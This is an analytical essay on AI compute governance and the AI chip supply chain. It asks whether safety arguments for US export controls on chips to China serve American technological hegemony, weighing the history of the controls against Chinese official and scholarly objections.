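# Do safety arguments for controlling AI chips legitimize American technological hegemony?

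## What is compute governance, and what does the charge of hegemony mean?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute governance means steering the development or use of AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting that power. It has become a policy question because frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, need very large numbers of advanced chips, and a handful of firms in the United States and a few allied countries make nearly all of those chips. The US government has used this position since October 2022 to limit what China can buy. Many researchers who fear catastrophic accidents or misuse want governments to use it for safety as well.

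Critics in China, in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) and among opponents of concentrated power reply that the safety argument gives American dominance a respectable justification. Chinese officials call that dominance "technological hegemony". The criticism is hard to assess as usually stated, partly because it depends on how chips give anyone power over AI, and partly because critics who seem to agree are often making different charges.

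### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is the input governments can most readily control. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can easily copy them and nobody can recall them. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. Chips are physical objects, and while one user is using a chip's capacity, no one else can use that same capacity.

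Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in one place, along with the electricity and cooling to run them. A data centre of the type that trained GPT-4 probably has a power capacity above 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 140 sites of that size in the world in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips, or rents them out through a cloud service, can refuse a user. It is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, put the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia processor. Epoch had to work from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and a government with the power to demand records could count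 more accurately.

The last property is the concentration of supply. Several steps in making an AI chip are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms or states control them that they can deny access to everyone else. Newcomers cannot quickly add capacity. The machines that print the finest circuits, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

These advantages weaken over time. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, so each year a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. A finished model is also a file that thieves can steal, and individual copies run on relatively little hardware. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason to govern development as well as use, since regulators can still see what is happening during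 a large training run.

### The supply chain in 2026

| Step | Main firms | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Broadcom | United States |
| | Huawei | China |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| | Samsung | South Korea |
| | SMIC | China |
| Lithography for the most advanced chips | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Tokyo Electron, SCREEN, Advantest | Japan |

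Nvidia leads in chip design, though estimates of its lead depend on what is counted. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) puts its share of the world market for AI processors at 88%, a figure from a 2024 report, while BlueDot Impact puts its share of chip sales at about 70%. Some of Nvidia's customers also compete with it. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, mainly because it designs its own processors, called TPUs. Amazon also designs its own, and Broadcom has a growing business in custom chips, which Tom's Hardware surveys in *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Epoch AI's sales data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. All but Huawei are American, so the United States would still lead if Google overtook Nvidia.

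Fabrication, the physical manufacture of the chip, happens mostly in Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. TSMC depends on ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Some analysts argue that older machines could make high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently. China's SMIC has been partly catching up, but Ereli expects China to remain constrained in making the most advanced chips for some years.

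Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The United States is thus strongest in design and ownership, the two ends of the supply chain, and relies on other governments' cooperation for much of the middle.

### What governments can do with compute

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who is building what. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places its strictest reporting duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, who must tell the EU's AI Office about safety tests and serious incidents. Allocation is influencing who gets compute and for what. The best-known example is export controls, laws that forbid sending listed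 goods abroad or require a licence to do so, but a public computing programme for university researchers also counts. Enforcement is making sure people follow the rules. One proposal is a chip that stops working when its owner connects it to too large a cluster. This is a type of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use. Nobody has yet tried such mechanisms at scale.

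The scheme leaves open who does the governing. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for any "(ideally legitimate) authorities", including companies, standard-setting bodies and coalitions of governments. Their possible measures include an international chip registry and the redistribution of AI development across countries, and they warn that compute governance can centralise power. But the authority that can act on the chip supply today is mostly the American government, and the dispute about hegemony is about how far that government falls short of the legitimate authority they describe as ideal.

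### Hegemony as an accusation and as a description

The Chinese government makes the charge most fully in *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a Foreign Ministry text that China Daily (2023) reprinted. The Conversation dates the original to 20 February 2023 and calls it an indictment of two centuries of alleged American interference. The chapter on technology accuses the United States of seeking to deter other countries' development "by wielding monopoly power, suppression measures and technology restrictions". It says American trade pressure in the 1980s drove Japan's chipmakers from 50% of the market to 10%. The ministry's main complaint is that Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment and phones, lost its American supply of chips. A few weeks earlier, after reports of tighter limits on Huawei, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had called such practices "blatant technological hegemony" (Fortune,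 2023).

In this usage, hegemony includes a purpose. The ministry alleges that Washington stretches the idea of national security and puts "democracy" and "human rights" labels on technology to "fabricate excuses" for a blockade. AI safety is not among the excuses listed in the 2023 chapter, but it would fit the pattern, and a reader who already accepts the charge will tend to see it as another excuse.

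Scholars of international political economy use "hegemony" mainly as a descriptive term. The British scholar Susan Strange set out the most useful version in *States and Markets* (1988), and Gwynn reproduces the central passage in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*. Strange distinguished relational power, the ability to make another state do something, from structural power, the ability to shape the frameworks within which other states, firms and scientists have to operate. She summarized structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done" and held that it comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. She was arguing against the belief, common among American scholars at the time, that the United States had lost its hegemony. In her view, Washington and its corporations still had their structural power and "may have changed their mind about how to use it".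 She therefore treated who has structural power and how they use it as separate questions.

Ereli proposes that compute is either a fifth source of structural power or the material base on which Strange's four sources now rest. The second version seems better, because chips already fall under production, and the models that run on them fall under knowledge, where Strange placed those who can "limit or decide the terms of access". In either case, a country with good engineers and plenty of phones may still have no say in how others build AI or in the terms on which it can use their systems.

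Strange's theory explains little about how a state uses such a position to pressure others. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain this in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Newcomers to a global network tend to connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, so most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more generally as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage over others".

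To use a hub this way, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions able to exploit it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies together had both for SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, so they could collect information and cut off adversaries. On the internet, Washington could collect information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. For chips, American licensing law supplies the institutions, but the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, which is why the Foreign Ministry complains in its text that Washington lobbied the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports.

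Farrell and Newman's theory is uncomfortable for advocates of compute governance because the properties that make compute attractive to a safety regulator also make it useful for coercion. Visibility in Sastry and colleagues' scheme is the panopticon effect, and allocation by export control is the chokepoint effect. This does not show that the regulator is insincere. Farrell and Newman insist that businesses built these networks for efficiency and that states found them ready to use; European and American banks set up SWIFT in the 1970s partly to avoid depending on a single New York bank. Both the Chinese and the scholarly senses of hegemony refer to one state's ability to use control of a key technology to set the terms on which others may develop. The Chinese sense adds that the state does so on purpose and lies about why.

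### The motive, effect and legitimation claims

Critics who say that AI safety serves American hegemony may be making any of three claims. The motive claim is that the people who invoke safety want American dominance and use safety as a pretext. The effect claim is that the controls entrench American dominance whatever anyone intends. The legitimation claim is that safety research makes this dominance look rightful to people who would otherwise object. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a policy sincerely meant to improve safety can still entrench dominance. An honest argument can also legitimate a policy that officials adopted for other reasons, and criticism of safety researchers most often depends on this possibility.

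Testing the motive claim requires evidence of why officials adopted the controls, such as records of how they decided, who drafted the rules, and whether the controls follow the danger or the rivalry where the two diverge. A strict version of the claim, that safety played no part, also requires that the controls would have looked the same without safety concerns. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics and found mixed motives. The camp that favoured tight export controls combined the wish to prevent a reckless race among several AI powers with the older wish to preserve America's technological lead. Others wanted to use chips as a bargaining tool, or to sell them widely so that American technology would become entrenched abroad. This is good evidence that safety was never the only reason, but it doesn't settle whether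 the strict version is true.

Official wording is weak evidence for or against the charge of hegemony. When China proposed in October 2026 to restrict exports of 40 technologies, including AI models and chip designs, its commerce ministry cited national security and the need to keep AI "under human control", according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Anyone who infers a pretext from such phrases alone in Washington's case must infer one in Beijing's too. Controls may also have motives other than safety or dominance. After Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, China's Foreign Ministry again accused it of overstretching the concept of national security, but the Chinese scholar Chen Hong, in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, traced the rule partly to domestic pressure and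 "departmental power struggles".

The effect claim depends on who can build frontier AI, on whose terms, and how that compares with a world without the controls, whatever the intentions behind them. That comparison is difficult. American firms' share of world compute rose from 63% to 71%, which fits the claim, but heavy spending on data centres could have produced the same rise without the controls. The effects on China are also mixed. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, from December 2026, the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, yet Alibaba is training the next version of its Qwen model on in-house chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Farrell and Newman mention a precedent in Germany, which responded to Britain's control of submarine telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless.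 Controls might therefore entrench dominance for a few years but undermine it over twenty, so a critic who makes the effect claim should say which period they mean.

The legitimation claim is about how people receive the safety argument. To test it, one would ask whether officials cite safety research when they defend the controls, whether allied governments or scientists accept on safety grounds what they would refuse as plain rivalry, and whether the researchers would still recommend control over chips if another state held the chokepoints. Evidence that the controls do not need the researchers' support would weaken the claim, but proof of the researchers' sincerity would not. Winter-Levy recounts that Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's safety-oriented executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". But Ereli observes that the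 premise that access to chips is America's to grant or withhold survived the change of administration in 2025, so safety can hardly be what made the controls acceptable to that party's leaders. If safety arguments legitimate the controls, they most plausibly do so for foreign governments and AI researchers, and a critic has to show that they have this effect on those groups.

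## How did AI safety arguments become part of the case for chip controls?

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, blames the American chip controls partly on AI safety researchers. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, mid-2025), he traces the controls to two ideas. One is compute governance, which he says was popularized by people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He names the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as an indirect source of this idea and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, as an influential one. The other is the idea of chokepoints, which spread among Washington officials and think tanks.

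Triolo argues that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about the misuse of AI turned into a worry about China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, then tied advanced compute to national security in a speech in autumn 2022, and the first sweeping controls followed in October. Triolo opposes the controls and blames them for blocking cooperation on safety. His order of events is mostly right, but it is much harder to show that the earlier ideas caused the later decisions.

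### Chips in the early safety literature

Bostrom is a weak starting point for this history. The paper Triolo has in mind appears to be *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which is about whether developers should share things such as their source code, data and safety techniques. In the passage Triolo quotes in a footnote, Bostrom judged that a company or small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from "controlling the lion's share of the world's computing power". As policy advice, that would have been a reason to worry about algorithms before chips.

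Brundage and colleagues came closer in a report that grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford and surveyed how criminals, hostile groups and authoritarian governments might use AI over the following five years. They discussed compute mainly in an appendix of research questions, where they compared monitoring computing hardware to monitoring fissile material and observed that nobody was running a major public effort to track the world's computing resources. They wrote that such tracking would be valuable if governments later wanted "enforceable limitations on how hardware could be used". They also discussed building access restrictions and audit features into AI chips, an early version of today's hardware-enabled mechanisms.

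Triolo overstates the report's attention to compute in crediting it with "highlighting compute as a key factor". None of its four main recommendations concerns compute, and it asks whether monitoring compute might simply encourage countries or firms to race for more. It also excludes races between competing groups from its scope, so it had little reason to consider which country should hold more chips. It does raise the possibility of pretext, though by companies, warning that nobody should use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness".

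A month later, Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave chips much more attention. Hwang followed the supply chain from Nvidia to TSMC, predicted that computing power would become an important arena in the geopolitics of AI, and discussed hardware as a lever for policy. He also described the export controls that the Commerce Department already applied to high-performance computers. It sorted countries into tiers, reviewed sales above certain performance thresholds, and could block them on national security or anti-terrorism grounds. In this case, the AI literature took the idea from export-control practice. Sastry and colleagues published their general case for compute governance in February 2024, sixteen months after the October 2022 controls, so it cannot have prompted them.

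### People and money

Triolo's most specific claims concern funding and personnel. He writes in The Cairo Review that Open Philanthropy was a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. Open Philanthropy is a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, which puts great weight on preventing human extinction. Triolo calls CSET an early driver of the idea that chokepoints could slow China. He says several of its former officials then drove the export controls from inside the White House and the Commerce Department and "heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking".

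He doesn't name these officials or say what they drafted. Even if he is right about the funding and the jobs, he would still have to show that the officials acted on safety grounds. By his own description, CSET contributed a focus on China as a rival state, which someone could share without any interest in AI accidents.

The public documents do show that the circles overlapped. The 2018 report's 26 authors included Helen Toner, then at Open Philanthropy, and Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They also included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic, which now argues for strict controls on chips for China. Jake Sullivan opened a speech at Georgetown on 12 October 2022 by thanking Scharre, among others, for bringing the audience together (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake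 Sullivan*, 2022).

That was five days after the first controls took effect, and thanking a host is not evidence of what the two men had said to each other beforehand. Washington's technology-policy world is small, and one could find similar links between Sullivan and chip companies or the armed forces. Showing influence would require memos, drafts, or testimony from the people who wrote the rule.

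### Sullivan's speech and the size of the lead

The speech that matters most for Triolo's account came earlier, on 16 September 2022, when Sullivan addressed a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group concerned with technological competition. He said American export controls had until then followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. A chip too advanced to sell one year could therefore be sold once American firms had moved on. In the September *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he dropped that approach for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. For these, he said, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

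His reasons were military and economic. He said that advances in computing were driving "advanced military modernization efforts" and that competitors were stealing American technology and using it "against us or their own people". He also said that the controls the United States and its allies had put on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be used not only for prevention but also to "impose costs on adversaries".

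Sullivan mentioned AI as one of several important computing technologies, and he said nothing about AI accidents, loss of control over AI systems, or a need to slow AI development. He looked forward to a national research resource that might give any researcher in the United States access to advanced AI infrastructure. Someone mainly worried that AI was advancing too fast would probably not have welcomed this.

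The rivalry with China was not new to Sullivan either. In July 2021, he told a summit of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, about the danger of strategic competitors dominating critical supply chains and "leveraging that dominance coercively" (Sullivan, 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The Chinese Foreign Ministry now accuses Washington of doing roughly what he feared others would do to the democracies. Sullivan's speeches fit the chokepoint idea, one of Triolo's two sources, much better than they fit the other, compute governance.

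The best-known label for the policy is "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government should restrict only a few technologies, but severely. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo attributes the phrase to speeches Sullivan gave that autumn, though it does not appear in his 16 September speech. Triolo thinks the policy was never that narrow. Sullivan had described leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy as a national security imperative, and Triolo takes this to cover entire supply chains, from semiconductors to wind turbines. This stretches the September speech somewhat, because Sullivan wanted to lead in all three fields partly through subsidies and recruitment, and chips were his only example of a technology in which the lead had to be as large as possible.

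Triolo has a better point about the threshold for "advanced" logic chips. In October 2022 officials set it at the 16/14-nanometre generation, when leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometre chips, which are newer and denser. He treats this as a failure to define "advanced", but officials who wanted the largest possible lead would have good reason to set the threshold well behind the frontier.

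### The reasons given for the October 2022 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the controls on 7 October 2022. Companies now needed a licence to send chips above a set level of performance, or computers containing them, to China, and officials would refuse most applications. BIS extended the requirement to some products that foreign firms make with American technology. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to obtain a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. According to BIS, the measures took effect in phases, starting with the equipment restrictions.

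The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) opens with the official reasons for the controls, which were China's military modernization, including its development of weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". A summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), quotes the bureau's announcement that the aim was to restrict China's access to "certain high-end chips used in military applications".

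BIS mentioned AI repeatedly in this explanation, always as something that makes China's armed forces and police more capable. None of its reasons concerned AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend, criminals or terrorists misusing them, or developers neglecting safety in a race. It mostly cited its own earlier rules and the April 2021 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

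A broader definition of "safety" could include state repression as a misuse of AI. Brundage and colleagues discussed surveillance, which they thought most worrying in authoritarian states, so the bureau's human rights reason overlaps with their concerns. But they distinguished their subject from AI safety, which they defined as preventing unintended harm. People can also object to the surveillance of Chinese citizens without having read about AI risk.

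The military explanation leaves some things unexplained. BIS noted that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030". An ambition to lead isn't a military use, and it is hard to see why BIS mentioned it unless officials objected to the ambition itself. The controls also reach far beyond the armed forces, since a Chinese hospital needs a licence just as a weapons laboratory does. BIS justified this breadth by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry, which made it hard to tell who would end up using a given item.

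Triolo finds this answer weak. He calls military-civil fusion a vague policy that Chinese sources describe as modelled partly on American practice, says that China's leading generative AI companies are civilian, and reports that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the October controls. If he is right, the controls were much broader than the danger required, perhaps because officials wanted to hold China back generally, or because they preferred blocking many harmless sales to missing a harmful one. His point about generative AI is weaker for 2022 than for later years, because the bureau's examples were weapons design, battlefield systems and surveillance, and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

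BIS's rulemaking process also makes outside influence hard to trace. Citing urgency, BIS issued the equipment controls without prior public notice and comment, and invited comments only afterwards. If safety researchers shaped those controls, they did so through their publications or in private conversations.

### Would officials have acted without the safety literature?

A defender of the controls can answer Triolo that officials had their own military reasons and would have restricted the chips even if nobody in Oxford had written about compute. The earlier listings of Chinese organisations are good evidence for this. In February 2015, three years before the report on malicious use, the Commerce Department put four of them on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special licensing requirements, because it believed their supercomputers were used for work on nuclear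 explosives. It added five more in 2019 for their military ties and their work on exascale computing, the fastest class of supercomputer, and another seven in 2021 for supporting China's armed forces or weapons programmes. All sixteen were among the 28 organisations on which BIS tightened restrictions in October 2022.

American concern about chips is older still. Hwang traces the worry about manufacturing moving to Asia to the rise of Japan's chip industry in the 1970s. In the following decades, the government put $870 million into SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip firms, because it feared Japanese dominance. This history helps the defender, since the government cared about chips without prompting from AI researchers. It also helps the critic, because Japan was an ally, so the wish to stay ahead in chips evidently did not depend on having a military enemy.

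The defender's case is stronger for the decision to impose controls than for their details, because some controls of this kind would probably have come without safety researchers, while the exact thresholds might have been different. Earlier listings had targeted particular organisations, but in October 2022 officials restricted a class of chips for a whole country. According to Triolo, they were targeting the most advanced processors for training frontier models. Safety researchers may have helped officials see why training runs were worth targeting, but military planners or engineers at any large AI company could have told them the same thing.

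The safety argument for controls on China is easier to document after 2022. Amodei is the clearest case. In 2017, as Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review, he warned that an AI race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By late 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to seek a clear advantage in AI, partly by "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips". In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House's science office to keep strict controls on chips for China. Triolo thinks compute governance ideas also influenced the AI Diffusion Rule. By then Washington had been restricting chips for more than two years, and safety advocates were giving new reasons for an existing policy.

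The claim that safety is a pretext therefore fits 2022 badly. Neither Sullivan, in his September speech, nor BIS, in its stated reasons, invoked AI safety, and Sullivan said openly that he wanted the largest possible lead. A critic could instead argue that military danger was the pretext at that stage, citing Sullivan's goal, the remark about 2030 and where the controls drew the line. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, disagrees. According to Triolo, he holds that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance. The documents alone can't settle the disagreement, because Sullivan described preserving America's edge in science and technology as both a domestic and a national security matter, and an official who believes that has no need to use one as cover for the other.

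## What do Chinese officials and scholars object to?

Sullivan treated a lead in chips as a security goal in its own right. Chinese officials reject that view, and most of their objections to particular American rules follow from this. They stated the argument most concisely on 14 January 2025, the day after the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. About 18 allies would be nearly exempt, some 120 countries would face caps, and China, Russia and Iran would get nothing, according to Reuters figures in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025).

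### The official argument

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a Chinese reporter's question about the US export control rule, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls to suppress China (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). He called AI "humanity's common asset" and said it should not open another gap between rich and poor countries. He also said that Washington had split the world into tiers "to maintain its supremacy", and that its "real purpose" was to deny developing countries, including China, the right to scientific progress of their own.

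The description of the tiers is accurate. The rule gave the freest access to countries close to Washington, although sorting buyers by the risk of chips leaking to China would probably have produced similar top and bottom tiers.

The claim about motive has much less evidence behind it. Guo's only evidence was that many American technology companies and industry associations had spoken out against the measures. China's Commerce Ministry had cited the same opposition a day earlier, in the statement that Global Times carried. But the companies that the newspaper went on to quote were complaining that the rule would damage American dominance. Nvidia said it would "only weaken America's global competitiveness", and Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, feared "handing most of the global AI and GPU market to our Chinese competitors". Their objections support the charge that the rule was hasty and excessive,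 but they don't show that it would preserve American supremacy, and they reveal little about what American officials wanted. Nvidia did say that the rule would do nothing for American security, which helps Beijing's case a little, but Nvidia makes its money by selling the chips in question. Sullivan's public statement that he wanted the largest possible lead would have been better evidence for Guo to quote.

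The Commerce Ministry also called the rule a blatant violation of multilateral trade rules. It named no provision, and World Trade Organization law contains an exception for national security, so the ministry would have to show that the exception doesn't apply. Its complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" is more precise. It objected that the rule hindered third parties' normal trade with China, which readers can check in the rule's text.

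Neither ministry mentioned AI safety. Both were responding to an argument about national security, as the Foreign Ministry was in its 2023 text on hegemony. The omission matters less in Chinese than it would in English, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Someone who already believes that Washington stretches *anquan* too far can make the same complaint about AI safety in the same words.

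The claim that the controls deprive China of progress is also hard to reconcile with what Chinese officials say about Chinese AI. In summer 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), China's Commerce Ministry replied that some Chinese models already had "world-leading capabilities". It called the threat "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", according to the translation by Georgetown's CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Ma Jihua, an industry observer whom Global Times interviewed in January 2025, said that Chinese telecom operators and some computing centres already used almost only domestic chips. If these accounts are right, the controls have largely failed to hold China back. Officials can still object to the attempt, but their argument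 then depends on America's motive, for which they have the least evidence.

Ma may have overstated it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from China's main AI conference, concludes that the limits on compute are real and that Chinese companies are adapting to them. This supports the modest claim that the controls hinder Chinese developers without stopping them.

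### Digital hegemony

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, makes the broadest version of the charge in an article for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's flagship journal, published some time after the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated the full article as *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*. She defines digital hegemony as a few countries' use of their combined advantages in technology, platforms, data, rules and narratives to dominate the global order.

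She explains how the parts reinforce one another. American companies lead in key technologies, from Nvidia's processors to operating systems. Platforms such as app stores and cloud services extend that lead to other countries, where they collect data that improves the technology. Rules and standards then make the arrangement hard to change. She notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. The power she describes is close to Strange's concept of structural power.

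Export controls are a small part of this picture, so lifting them would not satisfy Cai. In her view, Washington blocks other countries from catching up if it refuses to sell chips, and draws buyers further into an American system if it sells them. A theory that counts both as hegemony is hard to test. Cai could answer that the fault in both cases is that Washington decides alone, but she would then need to describe a non-hegemonic American chip policy, and her closing appeals to sovereign equality and open cooperation are too general to do that.

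She makes claims about motive, effect and legitimation, which are often run together in this debate. She says that American technology "in essence" serves monopoly, and that poorer countries end up supplying users and data while the profits go elsewhere. She also says that the United States uses rules and standards to give its story "legitimizing packaging", but by this she means the language of openness and freedom rather than safety. According to her, American negotiators describe their own platforms as open, but describe other countries' requirements to store data domestically as trade barriers.

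Cai complains in the article that global governance gives priority to issues such as AI safety, while developing countries struggle to get a hearing for their demands to take part in rule-making. She doesn't say that the dangers are invented. Her complaint is plausible, but she offers no evidence from actual agendas or negotiations.

Her translator reasonably objects that she treats American companies and the American state as a single actor. Tracking People's Daily points to recent friction between Washington and both Anthropic and Nvidia. The January 2025 statements also count against her view, since in them both Chinese ministries cited American technology companies' objections against the White House. Cai is more conciliatory in an academic article, *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?"), where she argues that intertwined industries, shared risks and cross-border technical communities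 hold the two powers back from outright confrontation. She calls the result "symbiotic competition". The *Qiushi* article is best read as a political text by a scholar who holds more complicated views.

### Technological hegemonism

In *被围困的全球化* ("Globalization under Siege", 2025), Wu Ying and Shen Wei of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's law school treat technological hegemonism as a kind of techno-nationalism, the belief that a country's security and wealth depend on having advanced technology of its own. They argue that developing countries hold this belief defensively because they remember colonial humiliation, while established technological powers use it offensively to stop others from overtaking them. Like the Foreign Ministry, Wu and Shen cite American pressure on Japan's chipmakers in the 1980s as a precedent.

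They see three changes in the recent version. Governments now treat more and more of the economy as a security question. Scholars call this securitization, which means presenting something as an existential threat so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Governments also describe technical rivalry as a contest of values. Washington increasingly acts through small groups of allies, as in the 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment.

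The clearest legitimation claim in this literature concerns values. Wu and Shen quote Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, who in 2019 attributed China's advances to an authoritarian model and America's to freedom and human rights. They argue that such talk tries to make containment look reasonable and lawful. The quotation shows an official offering this justification, but not that it persuaded anyone who would otherwise have objected, which the legitimation claim requires. In Wu and Shen's account, as in Cai's, the supposed sources of legitimacy are democracy and national security. The charge that AI safety research legitimizes containment is much harder to find in Chinese writing than the Western debate would suggest.

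Wu and Shen think the controls protect the leading countries' advantage to some degree in the short run but damage it in the long run. They cite a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that a complete ban on chip sales to China would reduce American firms' revenue by $83 billion a year, eliminate 124,000 jobs, and cut at least $12 billion from research budgets. If those figures are roughly right, a government interested only in dominance would have reason to hesitate. The claim about American motives would then hold only if officials are short-sighted or have other aims, such as limiting China's weapons.

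### Technological autonomy as part of sovereignty

Guo said that developing countries had a right to progress but did not explain where that right comes from. Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, offers a basis for it in Zhao (2025), *人工智能治理中的技术自主权* ("Technological Autonomy in AI Governance"). He says it is now widely accepted that state sovereignty extends to cyberspace, because what happens there affects a country's security and development. He argues that cyberspace includes networks and the data and basic technologies underneath them, including AI, so sovereignty must also cover a state's ability to develop those technologies independently.

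From this he concludes that a state may manage innovation on its own territory, choose its own partners for technical cooperation, and answer outside interference with countermeasures of equal weight. He says the American announcement of 13 January 2025 went beyond legitimate competition because it drew the supply of high-performance chips into geopolitics. His argument is mainly about effects, so much of it would hold even if American motives were pure.

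But the United States is also a sovereign state, and if every state may choose its partners, Washington may decline to sell chips to China. Zhao says elsewhere that no state may obstruct another's equal capacity to innovate, which would rule out that refusal, so he needs some way to decide between the two principles. He concedes that the central challenge to his theory is how to tell which acts infringe a state's autonomy. He proposes asking whether an act threatens the state's network security and how badly it affects the state's capacity for independent innovation. A large enough refusal to sell could count as an infringement under that test, but so could many ordinary commercial decisions.

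His principle is more persuasive against controls that reach into third countries. When Washington requires a licence for foreign products made with American technology, or presses the Dutch government to stop a Dutch company from selling, it interferes with others' choice of partners. The Commerce Ministry, Cai and Zhao all make some version of this objection. It is probably the strongest in the Chinese literature, because it doesn't depend on a theory of American motives or on proof that China has fallen behind. A defender of the controls would have to argue that the danger justifies overriding other states' choices, or that those states agreed.

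### Compute governance and checks on chips

Chinese writers who discuss compute governance directly tend to treat it as a problem of distribution. Yang Miaoxin, Zhang Shenglan and Li Qing (2024), in *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理* (on great-power rivalry, AI and supply-chain security), argue that a few countries hold a "compute monopoly". They say other countries must depend on those countries for servers and chips, and that the monopoly holders can set exclusive standards or close markets. They propose an international mechanism for sharing compute, with loans, equipment and training for developing countries. Their figure for China's shortfall, 120 million servers a year, is implausibly large, and they credit it to the data firm IHS Markit without naming a report.

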